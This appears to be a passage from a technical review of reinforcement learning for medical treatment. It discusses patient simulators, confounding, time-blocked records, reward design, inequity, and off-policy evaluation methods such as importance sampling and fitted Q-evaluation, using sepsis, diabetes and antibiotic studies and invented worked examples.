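Lee and colleagues relied on old records partly because they had no reliable simulator. In a simulator, a program can test doses without harming anyone. It can also return a patient to the same starting point and try a different treatment, which gives both potential outcomes, while a chart contains only one. Because the program chooses the treatments, doctors' unrecorded reasons can't confound the comparison. The program can also try a rare treatment 3,000 times, even if the records contain only 3 cases.

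But all those 3,000 outcomes come from the simulator's equations. If those equations exaggerate the treatment's benefit, further training will make the policy use it more, and the policy will still score well when tested in the same simulator. The Medicaid estimate has the same weakness because it compares two simulated futures, even though the patients were real.

### Simulated sepsis patients

MedGym is a set of simulators that Wang and colleagues built from the records of sepsis patients in MIMIC-III. Each simulator represents one patient and combines simplified equations of physiology with a neural network that corrects their errors. It predicts how six measurements change as a policy adjusts three treatments. The reward depends mainly on the SOFA score, which rates organ failure from 0 to 24 (higher is worse), and includes a penalty for using vasopressors. The researchers track lactate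 separately as a measure of safety.

They trained some policies on a patient's own simulator, some on a simulator for a cluster of similar patients, and some on one for the whole population. They then tested all of them on the individual simulators of 70 patients whose data had not gone into the cluster or population versions. These are the results with treatment changes at fixed intervals:

| Policy trained on | Average SOFA score | Time with lactate in the safe range |
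|---|---|---|
| The patient's own simulator | 6.4 | 97% |
| A cluster simulator | 7.2 | 91% |
| The population simulator | 8.0 | 89% |

The experiment gives some idea of how much training on the wrong simulator hurts performance. The population simulator was built from the same database and with the same method as the individual ones, yet training on it still made the average score 1.6 points worse. A real patient could easily differ from any of these simulators by more than the simulators differ from one another.

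A hospital could not reproduce the results in the top row, because the individual simulators use the patient's whole recorded course, including what happened after the treatment decisions. The records don't show how the same patient would have responded to another dose, so the simulators estimate this using the equations and the neural network's extrapolation from the doses the patient did get. Wang and colleagues offer MedGym as a way to compare learning methods, and its results are better suited to that than to supporting a treatment recommendation.

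The results also show that a higher reward does not always mean safer treatment. Letting the individual policies choose when to change treatment improved the average SOFA score from 6.4 to 6.2, but patients spent slightly less time in the safe lactate range. Both differences are small compared with the variation between patients.

### A ward with antibiotic resistance

Prescribing antibiotics for one patient can affect whether the drugs work for the next. A study of separate patient records would miss this effect, which makes antibiotics a good case for simulation. *Reinforcement Learning for Antibiotic Stewardship in a Simulated Hospital Ward* (Lee and Liu, 2026) simulates 200 patients over 30 days. Susceptible and resistant bacteria compete inside each patient, and resistant bacteria spread by contact and through the environment. The policy chooses among three invented drugs, labelled narrow-spectrum,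 intermediate and broad-spectrum.

At the end of the month, an average of 48% of each patient's bacteria were resistant, compared with 63% under random prescribing, counting patients with no bacteria as zero. The cure rate was 48%, compared with 33%. Random prescribing is a very weak baseline, but related policies also beat two simple rules: matching the drug to the severity of the infection and banning the broad-spectrum drug.

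The policy gave the broad-spectrum drug to nearly all severe cases and the narrow-spectrum drug to about 97% of mild ones. That sounds like sensible medicine, but the reward largely dictated it. Lee and Liu added 15 points whenever a severe case got the broad-spectrum drug and subtracted 80 whenever a mild case did. The daily penalty for resistance was

0.4 × (p + 20w²)

where p is the resistant share of the patient's own bacteria and w is the ward average. Even if every bacterium on the ward were resistant, this would come to only 8.4 points. The weights applied afterwards don't make up the difference. The simulator also halves the broad-spectrum drug's effect in mild cases.

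The moderate cases are more informative. Using the broad-spectrum drug on them earned a smaller bonus of 5.5 points, and the policy chose it 96% of the time when resistance on the ward was low but only 50% when it was high. A policy trained with a much heavier resistance penalty almost never used the drug, and ended with more resistance and fewer cures than policies trained with lighter penalties. Lee and Liu suggest that this happened because severe infections lasted longer and had more time to spread. This is a useful hypothesis for hospitals that restrict their strongest antibiotics, but it rests on one trained policy for each penalty.

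Changing the transmission and mutation rates by 20% in either direction made little difference to the resistance result. Those tests did not vary the drugs' strengths, though the choice of drug depends heavily on them. The intermediate drug, for instance, costs more than the narrow-spectrum one and kills fewer resistant bacteria, so the policy unsurprisingly hardly ever chose it. Lee and Liu have not calibrated the simulated ward to hospital data and describe it as a testbed.

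### Simulated consultations

A simulated patient can also be a language model that answers questions. *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) trains Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to conduct whole consultations by text. Its actions are the messages it sends to the patient and the documents it files, including a diagnosis, an urgency rating and a management plan. The same model plays the patient, and another Gemini model wrote the roughly 57,000 cases and grades the results.

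In one case, a 33-year-old woman has swollen lips. Two weeks earlier she started lisinopril, a blood pressure drug that can cause such swelling, but she says only that she takes "a blood pressure pill" unless asked for its name. In the published example, the agent asks for the name, then tells her that a provider will discuss the next steps. In the documents it files, the agent diagnoses a reaction to lisinopril and advises stopping the drug and sending her to an emergency department.

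The judge scores each consultation from 0 to 3, before penalties, as

3 × (2/9 diagnosis + 3/9 management + 1/9 communication + 1/9 documentation + 1/9 history-taking + 1/9 style)

with each component on a scale from 0 to 1. Dangerous errors cost up to 3 points each, though the total deduction is capped at 3. There is also a penalty for running past 30 turns, without which the agent tended to ask about every possible symptom. The training method has the agent see the same patient several times and reinforces the consultations that scored better than the others, which is only possible with a simulated patient.

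The agent improved most in the questions it asked. In 200 cases designed to mislead it, it missed a warning sign in 31.5%, down from 45.5%, and gave a good diagnosis in 88%, up from 81%. In ordinary cases, the share with a good diagnosis rose only from 86.4% to 88.4%, which could be due to chance. These tests used the same marking scheme as the training, so Liévin and colleagues give more weight to outside benchmarks and human reviewers. Clinicians who didn't know which system was which preferred the trained agent to the original model in 87.6% of 97 cases.

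That is good evidence of better consultations, at least with simulated patients, but it doesn't show whether the treatments work, because the simulator doesn't model their effects. For example, the agent's plan to stop the lisinopril has no effect on the simulated woman's lips. The judge only compares the plan with the answer written into the case, so the agent can learn to ask the right question and give the accepted treatment, but it can't discover that the accepted treatment is wrong.

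### How directly the advice reaches the patient, and how soon anyone would know

If these systems were put to use, their mistakes would reach patients by different routes and take different lengths of time to show.

| System | What stands between advice and patient | When the result appears | Evidence for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicaid care management | Staff must arrange the help and the patient must accept it | Weeks to months | Modelled outcomes for 318 patients |
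| Duramax | A doctor prescribes and the patient takes the drug for years | Years | Estimated policy value and a concordance analysis |
| Loop diuretics | A doctor orders the drug that day | Hours for fluid loss, days for survival | Reweighted records of 6,805 stays |
| MedGym | In a hospital, only the staff adjusting the doses | Hours to days | Simulators of 70 patients |
| Antibiotic ward | A doctor prescribes | Days for the patient, weeks or longer for the ward | One invented ward |
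| ResidencyRL | Possibly nothing, if the patient reads the advice directly | Minutes to weeks, depending on the illness | A language-model judge and 97 blinded comparisons |

Sepsis treatment is the most immediately dangerous, since a wrong vasopressor dose can harm a patient within the hour, but staff can see blood pressure fall and change the dose. A poor choice of cholesterol drug produces no such warning sign. In the pooled trials described earlier, a standard reduction in cholesterol prevented about one event a year for every 280 people at low risk, so a doctor would not notice from a single practice's patients that Duramax's advice was slightly worse than their own.

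A policy can take a long time to evaluate even when each patient's result comes quickly. Doctors can see within a day whether a diuretic has helped a patient breathe more easily. But if Lee and colleagues are right, their policy prevents one death in about 63 hospital stays where its recommendation differs from what most doctors would do, so a hospital would need to follow many hundreds of such stays to distinguish that benefit from chance.

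Care management is slower and less direct, and patients can decline the help. Its most likely harm is also the easiest to overlook, because when a family doesn't get food assistance, the records don't show a bad treatment. Doctors can also overlook harm from antibiotics, because they may see the patient recover and never meet the person who later catches the resistant infection.

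## How can past records teach the wrong treatment?

This kind of harm can go unnoticed for a long time once a treatment rule is in use, so it is better to catch mistakes before then. Many mistakes come from the past records used to learn the rule. A learning method can work as designed and find the policy with the highest estimated reward, but still recommend a treatment that increases deaths.

### A helpful drug that seems to kill

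Suppose a hospital has treated 200 patients, half of them severely ill and half mildly ill. Its doctors gave a drug to most of the severe patients and to few of the mild ones (the figures are invented):

| | Got the drug | Survived | No drug | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80 | 40 (50%) | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| Mild | 20 | 19 (95%) | 80 | 72 (90%) |
| All | 100 | 59 (59%) | 100 | 80 (80%) |

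The drug raises survival by 10 percentage points in severe patients and by 5 in mild ones. But if nobody recorded severity, the computer has only the bottom row, where the drug appears to cut survival from 80% to 59%. It will learn never to give the drug and will predict that 80% of patients survive under this rule, when only 65% would. Under the doctors' own decisions 69.5% survived, and 72.5% would survive if everyone got the drug. More data would not help, because two million patients treated in the same way would give the same percentages.

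Recording severity solves the problem if the record is accurate. But if staff mislabel one patient in five, the drug still looks harmful in both groups. Among patients labelled severe, 53% survive with the drug and 65% without it. Among those labelled mild, the figures are 73% and 87%.

Researchers can cause the same problem when they compress an accurate record into a state. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) explain in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* that a state has to keep every factor that influenced both the doctors' choice and the outcome. They sorted sepsis patients' measurements into 100 clusters, used the clusters as states and learned a policy. Then they repeated the clustering four times from different random starting points. The new policies chose the same treatment as the first one only 26% of the time. With 200 clusters,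 agreement fell to 14%. The patients were the same throughout, so most of the recommendations must have depended on how the random clustering grouped the measurements.

Researchers can check how much damage a missing variable has done when the patients are simulated, but not when they are real. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment by Oberst and Sontag, who hid the glucose level and diabetes status of simulated sepsis patients from the program. The learned policy looked good in estimates from the old data but did badly when they ran it in the simulator.

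### What researchers can do about hidden confounders

Researchers can reduce this problem by asking clinicians what guides their decisions and including that information in the data, but they will rarely capture everything. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) accepts that sepsis doctors probably used information missing from the Boston database, although the database contains the most important factors, such as vital signs. It offers a learning method that allows for some hidden confounding. Researchers who use such a method still have to assume how strong the hidden influence could be, because they can't determine this from the records. In the example, allowing for a fairly strong influence would show that the 200 records fit a helpful drug as well as a harmful one. That uncertain result is better than a confident wrong answer, although it doesn't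 settle what to do.

Statisticians also routinely check covariate balance. They model how likely each patient was to get the treatment they got, then weight each patient by one divided by that probability. In the example, each treated severe patient would count as 1.25 patients and each treated mild patient as 5. The treated group then has the equivalent of 100 severe and 100 mild patients, and so does the untreated group. If the weighted groups still differ in age or blood pressure, something is wrong with the model of the doctors' choices.

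Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026) ran this check on the AI Clinician's set-up, with its 25 actions and up to 18 decisions per patient, in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*. The weights multiply from one decision to the next and soon become very large. Weighting made the groups more alike for only the first two or three decisions. Two standard ways of handling extreme weights seemed to restore the balance, but largely by cancelling the weighting. Spear and colleagues conclude that either the sepsis studies run a high risk of bias or the check doesn't work over so many decisions.

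The second explanation deserves at least as much weight as the first. Their measure divides the difference between two groups by its standard error, so perfectly balanced groups would score about 0.8 on average by chance. They nonetheless use a threshold of 0.25, which other researchers set for a different measure, and they admit that it may not apply to theirs. Even passing the check wouldn't show that the sepsis studies are sound, because it can only compare recorded characteristics.

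### When earlier treatment influences later treatment

In the example, each patient faced one decision. Over a series of decisions, a treatment can change the factors that guide the next one. Low blood pressure prompts a doctor to raise the norepinephrine dose, the drug changes the blood pressure, and the new reading influences the next dose. The new reading also helps predict whether the patient will survive. Statisticians call this time-varying confounding.

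Ordinary adjustment can't deal with it. Suppose researchers want to compare a day of high doses with a day of low doses. If they ignore the later blood pressure readings, they mix up the effect of the drug with the doctors' reasons for giving it. If they adjust for those readings as though they were fixed characteristics, they remove whatever benefit the first dose achieved by raising blood pressure. (The COVID-19 model that seemed to show a benefit from smoking made this second mistake.)

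The remedy is to take the decisions one at a time. Zhao lists the main statistical tools, including marginal structural models, which use weights like those above, and g-computation, which predicts each stage of a patient's course from the one before. The Bellman equation also works one step at a time, so RL can in principle handle time-varying confounding. But the state has to contain everything in the past that affects both the next treatment and the outcome, including the treatment already given.

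Several sepsis systems left out how much fluid a patient had already received. In another invented example, 200 patients have the same blood pressure now, but 100 have had little fluid so far and 100 have had a lot. More fluid raises survival in the first group from 80% to 85%. In the second group, whose lungs are already filling up, it lowers survival from 60% to 50%. Doctors know this, and give more fluid to 80 of the first group and 20 of the second. If the state omits past fluid, the records show 78% survival with more fluid and 64% without. The computer will then recommend more fluid for everyone, and survival will fall from the doctors' 71% to 67.5%. Confounding makes the treatment look better than it is, the opposite of its effect in the earlier example of unrecorded severity.

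Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) showed this effect in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* by training a deep RL system on data from 7,956 sepsis patients, both with and without the history of past doses. Without the history, the policy recommended a vasopressor at every decision. Its average recommended doses were 1.6 to 1.8 times as high for vasopressors, and 1.7 to 3.1 times as high for fluid, as when the history was included. Lu and colleagues call constant treatment obviously harmful, and note that all three earlier sepsis systems of this type had omitted the history. This is one of the few failures with a simple fix, which is to include the cumulative dose in the state.

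### Treatments that hardly any similar patients received

Now suppose the hospital records severity perfectly, but its doctors give the drug to all 100 severe patients, and half survive. The records contain no severe patients who went without the drug, so they provide no survival rate for that option. A neural network will still produce an estimate, and the nearest evidence is the mild patients who did well without the drug. If the estimate is above 50%, the policy will withhold the drug from severe patients, who need it most.

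Gottesman and colleagues found that policies learned from sepsis records tended to recommend minimal treatment for the patients with the worst organ failure. Nearly all of these patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so minimal treatment looked better because there was almost no record of its results. Lu and colleagues found that their policies also tended to recommend little treatment for the sickest patients, to whom doctors commonly gave the maximum doses of both treatments. For patients with mild organ failure, the policies were five to seven times as likely as doctors to give a vasopressor. Lu and colleagues suspect that the policies did not properly account for how ill the patients were.

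Lack of overlap is also central to the best-known attack on the AI Clinician, *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019). On each of the 500 versions of the model, the original paper had scored several policies, including one that never gave any fluid or vasopressor. Jeter, Josef and colleagues noticed an odd result in one of the paper's graphs, where this policy scored higher than the doctors in most versions.

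This happens because the scoring method estimates a policy's value from patients whose actual care matched the policy, and the patients who got no drugs were mostly the healthiest. For the same reason, never giving the drug in the first invented hospital would score 80%, against the doctors' 69.5%. Jeter and colleagues argue that this scoring method also favoured the AI Clinician. Some very sick patients die despite good treatment, and those deaths count against the doctors. A policy can score better by recommending different treatment for these patients, because their actual care then doesn't match the policy and their deaths hardly count against it.

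To see what the policy would advise, they built their own version and checked its advice for one patient. His blood pressure was below the recommended minimum for much of the time between hours 20 and 35, yet the policy advised no treatment.

Komorowski and colleagues replied that this patient proves nothing about their system. Jeter and colleagues had used 5,366 patients, all of whom received both fluid and vasopressor, and one-hour blocks instead of four-hour ones. The patient's doctors had also tolerated very low blood pressure for more than ten hours, which suggests unusual circumstances. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the method scores the policy of doing nothing only on the healthiest patients, but they denied that the AI Clinician benefited in the same way, since it gives more vasopressor than doctors do.

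The reply is right that the single patient came from a different model. It is less convincing about the scores, because recommending more vasopressor overall doesn't show that the system recommends it for the right people or that its score reflects what would happen to the sickest. Some of its developers already knew of the problem. Komorowski and two colleagues from the AI Clinician project also co-wrote the 2018 paper with Gottesman, which reported that one common estimator ranked never treating sepsis above every other policy.

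The usual remedy is to ban rare actions or use a conservative learning method, either of which keeps a policy close to what doctors did. Gottesman and colleagues point out that we shouldn't expect to find a brilliant treatment in old records if no clinician ever tried it. A computer can still work out which of the treatments doctors used had the best results. But these precautions don't correct for confounding.

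### Rewarding the wrong thing

The AI Clinician's reward was based only on survival, and Jeter and colleagues thought this goal was too distant. A vasopressor raises blood pressure almost at once, but the reward comes at the end of the record. They argued that, as a result, the program never learned the basic link between low blood pressure and the need for treatment, and might give the drug to a patient whose pressure was normal. Komorowski and colleagues answered that survival is what matters to patients, and that experienced doctors often warn junior ones against making the numbers look good.

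Survival is the right goal, but it gives the program only one piece of information per patient, after as many as 18 decisions. Hourly measurements are a slightly wrong goal, but they give the program much more information.

Many designers combine the two, so the weights matter. OVISS, an RL study of vasopressin in septic shock, subtracted 20 points for a death and added 1 whenever the norepinephrine dose came down. *ABC'S of AI*, a clinicians' guide to reading such studies, objects that nobody had calibrated these numbers against evidence and that small rewards can add up over many decisions. Before discounting, 21 dose reductions would outweigh a death. A falling dose is usually a good sign, but rewarding it could lead a program to cut the dose too early.

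Lu and colleagues tested how much the choice of reward matters. Their standard reward was the hourly improvement in a patient's predicted chance of surviving 30 days. When they replaced it with a long-term score based on survival time and organ function at the end of the stay, the policy recommended high doses of fluid more often. With one setting of the weights, it recommended the maximum dose 40% of the time.

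They also changed details that have no medical meaning. Swapping one type of neural network for a very similar one made the policy give fluid significantly more often. Restarting the training from different random numbers changed how much vasopressor it recommended, yet the policies' estimated values were about the same. A researcher who trained the system only once would not have seen this variation. Their learning method had no safeguard against rare treatments, so a more conservative method might have been steadier. They could not say which policy was best, because no patient had ever been treated under any of them.

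The list of available actions can distort advice in a similar way. When Gottesman and colleagues let a program decide only whether to put patients on a breathing tube, it recommended the tube noticeably more often than doctors used it. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more help, and the tube was the only help it could recommend. The overuse disappeared once they added fluid and vasopressors to its options.

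Clinicians should therefore help to choose the reward and the actions, and researchers should try several reasonable versions. Zhao takes a policy that changes completely after a small change in the reward as evidence that the researchers have not yet defined the problem properly. Zhao also advises against using a large penalty to represent something a doctor must never do, since enough reward elsewhere can outweigh any penalty. Removing the action is safer. Lu and colleagues suggest looking for the recommendations that stay the same under every change of settings, then studying those few with more stable statistical methods. That would give up most of what RL promises, but doctors would have specific recommendations to check.

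### When the clock reverses cause and effect

The man with septic shock might have his dose changed three times in an hour, but most sepsis policies divide his care into four-hour blocks. Lu and colleagues found that moving from one-hour to four-hour blocks made their policy recommend vasopressors 40% more often.

Past records can teach the wrong treatment when they are grouped into four-hour blocks, because a block doesn't preserve the order of events inside it. Suppose a patient's blood pressure collapses at 8.30, a nurse raises the vasopressor dose at 8.35, and the pressure is normal by 9.00. The record for 8.00 to 12.00 then shows a normal average pressure and a high dose. Jeter and colleagues warned that a program could learn to give vasopressors to patients with normal pressure. The state is supposed to describe what the doctor knew before acting, but here it includes the result of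 the treatment.

The recommended correction is to take the state from the previous block. Sun and Tang, crediting earlier work by Tang and colleagues, pair the measurements from one block with the treatment given in the next block. The program then receives the patient's condition from 4.00 to 8.00 and the doses from 8.00 to 12.00, so no measurement in the state can come after the treatment. Lu and colleagues instead solved the problem by ending each block at the moment of treatment and moving any later measurements into the next block.

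But taking the state from the previous block creates a new problem. Suppose a patient's blood sugar is normal until 10.00, when a test finds it high, and a nurse raises the insulin at 10.14. In the corrected data, the state from 4.00 to 8.00 shows normal blood sugar, the action is more insulin, and the next state shows high blood sugar. It looks as if the nurse gave extra insulin for no reason and this raised the patient's blood sugar.

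Frost and colleagues measured how often dividing patient records into time blocks puts events in the wrong order. In the current Boston database, they found 12,238 intensive-care patients on continuous insulin and about 41,000 cases in which staff responded to an abnormal glucose reading by changing the dose in the expected direction. Staff typically reacted to high sugar within 14 minutes and to low sugar within 8. When the researchers divided the records into blocks, more than 70% of these pairs of readings and dose changes were in the wrong order, and the share grew as the blocks got longer. Averaging within blocks also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low sugar and merged separate dose changes into one.

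Nearly all studies in this field use blocks. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline RL in health care and found that 43 had forced their data into regular intervals. Of the other seven, three already had regular data, three treated irregular visits as if they were evenly spaced, and only one modelled the actual time between decisions.

### A trial on virtual patients

To find out whether this harms patients, Frost and colleagues used the accepted simulator of type 1 diabetes, which had 10 virtual adults, 10 adolescents and 10 children. They used 18 of these patients for training, 6 for tuning and 6 for the final test. A separate RL program took the place of the clinician. The researchers stopped its training early, at 70% to 80% of its best performance, so that its decisions would be competent but leave room for improvement. It adjusted insulin at random intervals of between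 10 minutes and 2 hours, and produced 10 million time steps of records.

They made four versions of these records and trained three kinds of policy on each: a behaviour clone, conservative Q-learning (CQL) and implicit Q-learning (IQL). Every combination had 50 training runs. Finally, they let the policies treat the six test patients, and compared the results with what a standard method had predicted from the records alone. For CQL and IQL, the results were:

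| Training records | Result on virtual patients | Prediction from the records |
|---|---|---|
| Original timing | Better than the simulated clinician | Fairly accurate |
| Split into 10-minute decisions | No better than the clinician, apart from a modest gain for IQL | Fairly accurate |
| Two-hour blocks | No better than the clinician | Far too high |
| Four-hour blocks | Worse than the clinician | Far too high |

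Policies trained on four-hour blocks did up to 60% worse than those trained on the original timing. Results predicted from the blocked data were 1.5 to 3 times as good as those the policies achieved. A research team that used blocks could therefore have produced a policy worse than existing care, along with predictions that seemed to justify a clinical trial.

The predictions were wrong because they came from the same distorted records as the policies. If the blocks make a bad dose look good, CQL and IQL will choose that dose, and an evaluation on the same blocks will rate it highly. Splitting the records into 10-minute decisions did not reverse the order of any events, so the predictions were reasonable. The policies trained on these records had learned to correct the dose every ten minutes, so they did poorly in the irregular simulator, where a dose might have to stand for two hours. They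 also underperformed when they could correct it every ten minutes. Frost and colleagues suspect that small errors built up over the larger number of decisions.

Their remedy is to leave each decision at its real time and tell the program how long it lasted. In place of a fixed discount, the value of the next state is multiplied by a discount that depends on the gap:

Q(s, a) ≈ r + γ^Δt × V(s′)

Here Δt is the time until the next decision, and r is the discounted reward collected in the meantime. If γ is 0.99 per ten minutes, the value of the next state is multiplied by 0.99 after ten minutes and by about 0.89 after two hours. This is a semi-Markov decision process, which Fatemi, Wu and colleagues had already proposed for irregular medical records in *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* (2022).

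The harm may not be the same size in hospitals. Frost and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated state is simple, consisting of blood sugar, insulin, the time of day and recent carbohydrates, so a policy has little other information to use when blocks distort one of these. The gaps between decisions were also random, whereas a real nurse comes back sooner to a patient who is getting worse. They tested no method that learns a model of the patient first, and they did not study irregular measurements. No gap exceeded two hours, so every four-hour block merged several decisions, about four on average. The damage would presumably be smaller where doctors decide only a few times a day.

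In sepsis, the evidence on block length is less clear. Sun and Tang compared blocks of one, two, four and eight hours on the same patients in the Boston database, with the state taken from the previous block. With one of their two ways of modelling doctors' choices, the one-hour and two-hour blocks produced the best and most stable policies, but the pattern was different with the other. They judged all the policies on blocked records, the kind of evaluation that went wrong in the diabetes simulator. Their results are a reason to stop treating four hours as the default, but can't show that shorter blocks would save lives.

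### When unequal care looks like unequal benefit

The problems so far come from records that misrepresent what treatments do. Even when records describe past care accurately, a policy trained on them can learn to repeat the injustices in that care.

The simplest way is by imitation. If doctors gave one group of patients less pain relief than another, a behaviour clone will do the same, and a conservative method will tend to stay close to what the doctors did. A method based only on results can also go wrong. Suppose 90% of patients survive an operation with good follow-up care and 60% survive it without, while 72% survive with no operation (invented figures). In group X, 80% of patients got good follow-up care, compared with 30% in group Y, whose members had worse insurance.

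| | Survival with the operation | Survival without it | Learned advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group X | 84% | 72% | Operate |
| Group Y | 69% | 72% | Don't operate |

Patients in group Y would benefit as much as those in group X if they got the same follow-up. The computer can't improve the follow-up, so it treats poor follow-up as a fact about these patients and recommends against the operation. If the hospital takes this advice, it will get no new evidence that the operation could work for group Y. Zhao describes the same cycle in the allocation of scarce services, where giving a group less can reduce the benefit researchers observe, which can then seem to justify giving it less again.

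Hiding group membership from the computer doesn't solve this. If the groups were equal in size, the computer would recommend the operation for everyone, since average survival would be 76.5% with it and 72% without. But patients in group Y would be slightly worse off than before unless their follow-up also improved. A better remedy is to include follow-up among the actions, so that the policy can recommend it together with the operation. That requires records of enough patients in group Y who got good follow-up, and a hospital willing to pay for that care.

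Unequal care can also distort the state and the reward. Patients who get fewer tests have fewer recorded abnormalities and may look healthier than they are. Zhao points to widely used risk scores that built in racial disparities by using the cost of care as a measure of need. A group appears to need less care when less money has been spent on it. Rewarding lower costs could introduce the same error into a treatment policy.

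Researchers largely don't know how often learned treatment policies do this. Zhao gives no measured case, and the other sepsis and insulin studies described here were not designed to find one. Zhao recommends reporting treatments, benefits and outcomes separately for each group, with margins of error, since apparent equality based on few patients may be due to chance. Researchers also have to say which kind of equality they want. Giving everyone the same treatment and giving everyone the same chance of a good outcome can require different policies, and researchers can't determine from the records which is fairer.

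## Can a treatment rule be judged from old data alone?

Old data can sometimes show that a treatment rule is bad, but they can't confirm that a rule will help patients. Researchers still need to estimate how a new policy would perform before anyone tries it. Off-policy evaluation does this using data collected under the behaviour policy. It produced both the AI Clinician's value of 84.5 and the predicted fall in deaths under the Michigan diuretic policy.

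Some methods evaluate a policy using past patients who happened to be treated as it recommends. Others predict what would have happened if every patient had been treated that way. Both kinds need the same assumptions about confounding and overlap as learning the policy does, so an evaluation can repeat the errors made in learning.

### Reweighting past patients

Importance sampling gives each patient a weight, which is how much likelier their whole course of treatment would have been under the new policy than under their doctors:

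w = [π(a₁ | s₁) / μ(a₁ | s₁)] × [π(a₂ | s₂) / μ(a₂ | s₂)] × …

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the new policy takes action a in state s, and μ(a | s) is the probability that the doctors do. With N patients, each with a total reward R, the estimate is

value = (1/N) × Σ w × R

The estimate is the sum of each patient's reward times their weight, divided by the number of patients. Most learned policies recommend one action in each state, so π is 1 for that action and 0 for the rest. If a patient's doctors chose a different action even once, that patient's weight is zero and their reward adds nothing to the sum.

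The estimate is right on average if there is overlap, there are no unmeasured confounders and the doctors' probabilities are correct. Researchers have to estimate those probabilities, and the errors multiply across decisions. If the true probability is 50% at each decision and researchers estimate 55%, the weight after ten decisions is too small by a factor of 2.6.

Even with perfect probabilities, few patients' records match the policy over a long series of decisions. Suppose doctors chose the recommended action half the time at each of ten decisions. Only one record in 1,024 then matches the policy throughout, so 10,000 records yield about ten matches, each with a weight of 1,024. If the reward is 1 for survival and eight of the ten patients survived, the estimated survival rate is 8 × 1,024 / 10,000, or 82%. Another 10,000 records might by chance contain 13 matches and ten survivors, which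 would give an estimate of 102%.

Weighted importance sampling avoids impossible answers by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

value = Σ (w × R) / Σ w

The two sets of records now give 80% and 77%. This version, which Komorowski and colleagues used for the AI Clinician, is biased in small samples, but the bias shrinks as the data grow. It does not make up for having too few patients. Eight survivors out of ten patients is compatible with a true survival rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

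The shortage of matching records grows quickly as the policy departs further from usual practice or covers more decisions. If doctors agreed with it 90% of the time, about 3,500 of the 10,000 records would match. If they agreed half the time over 18 decisions, the maximum in the AI Clinician's data, one record in 262,144 would match, so the researchers would probably have none.

A refinement called per-decision importance sampling weights each reward only by the decisions that came before it. A patient whose care matched the treatment rule for three hours can still contribute three hours of rewards. This helps in diabetes, where each glucose reading can produce a reward, but not in a sepsis study where the only reward is for survival at the end.

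Gottesman and colleagues tried these estimators on sepsis records, splitting the data at random 50 times. The true value of any policy had to lie between −100 and +100, but the unweighted estimates varied over a range many orders of magnitude wider. The researchers took this as a warning about the weighted estimates too, since those look steadier without using data from any more patients.

### Effective sample size

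The number of patients an estimate really depends on is its effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

If every patient has the same weight, the effective sample size equals the number of patients. In the example above, it is about ten. If ten patients match but one has a weight of 100 and the other nine have a weight of 1, it is only 1.2, and the estimate depends almost entirely on one patient's outcome.

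A reader who finds a small effective sample size should treat the result as coming from a study of that size, however many patients the data included. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) evaluated policies for drugs that prevent clots after a stroke, using 44,894 patients from a Korean registry. The effective sample size was about 94, or 0.21% of the patients, roughly a fiftieth of the minimum Rhee had set. Each patient faced only two decisions, so the effective sample size can be this small even without a long series of decisions. Doctors had six possible treatments and used the most common one 35 times as often as the rarest. In a study of 94 patients, a survival rate near 80% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, which is more than the benefit of most treatments.

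If a paper doesn't report the figure, readers can't tell whether its result depends on ten patients or ten thousand, and they shouldn't count the result as evidence that the policy beats doctors. A narrow confidence interval doesn't make up for the omission, because researchers often calculate it by resampling the same records, which can't show what would have happened to kinds of patients who are missing from the matches.

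A large effective sample size shows only that the random error in an estimate is probably small. A policy that almost copies the doctors' decisions will have a large effective sample size, but hidden confounding will still bias its estimate.

### Predicting instead of matching

Fitted Q-evaluation uses all the records, including those of patients whose care didn't match. It estimates Q-values for one fixed policy:

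Q(s, a) ≈ r + γ × Σ π(a′ | s′) × Q(s′, a′)

This is the Bellman equation with the policy's own next choice in place of the best one. The computer starts with a rough guess, calculates the right-hand side for every recorded decision, fits a model to the answers and repeats until the values settle. The policy's estimated value is then the average, over patients' first states s₀, of

Σ π(a | s₀) × Q(s₀, a)

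In the earlier invented example, patients could get treatment B and, if it failed, C. Evaluating "B, then C" with this method requires estimates of how often B stabilises patients and how well C works after a failure. The estimate for C can use data from anyone who was in the same state, even if they reached it after a different first treatment. In effect, the method joins the first half of one patient's record to the second half of another's, so it needs far fewer records that match the whole treatment plan.

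The join is valid only if the state contains everything relevant from the patient's history. The fitted model must also be able to represent the true Q-values, and doctors must have tried the recommended actions often enough. Only three patients received the rare treatment E, and all of them survived by luck, so fitted Q-evaluation would overrate "B, then E", just as ordinary Q-learning did. Importance sampling would at least produce a tiny effective sample size in such a case, whereas fitted Q-evaluation gives a plausible-looking estimate whether or not the data support it. Distorted records can also make its estimates wrong, as the inflated predictions from time-blocked data in the diabetes simulator showed.

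Some researchers skip this step and report the Q-values that the policy learned during training, which tend to be too high. Across about 450 training runs, Rhee found that these values were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation. Both are estimates, so the gap alone doesn't show which is closer to patients' real outcomes. However, Rhee also cites a 2021 comparison by Tang and Wiens, in which fitted Q-evaluation ranked policies in nearly the right order (a correlation of 0.89), while learned Q-values ranked them poorly (below 0.3).

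Another approach is to build a simulator from the records and run the policy in it. In the sepsis data that Gottesman and colleagues used, 21% of patients died, giving the doctors' policy a value of about 30. If nobody had died, its value would have been about 50. Estimates from the simulated patients reached about 70, which would require every patient to survive and leave intensive care much sooner.

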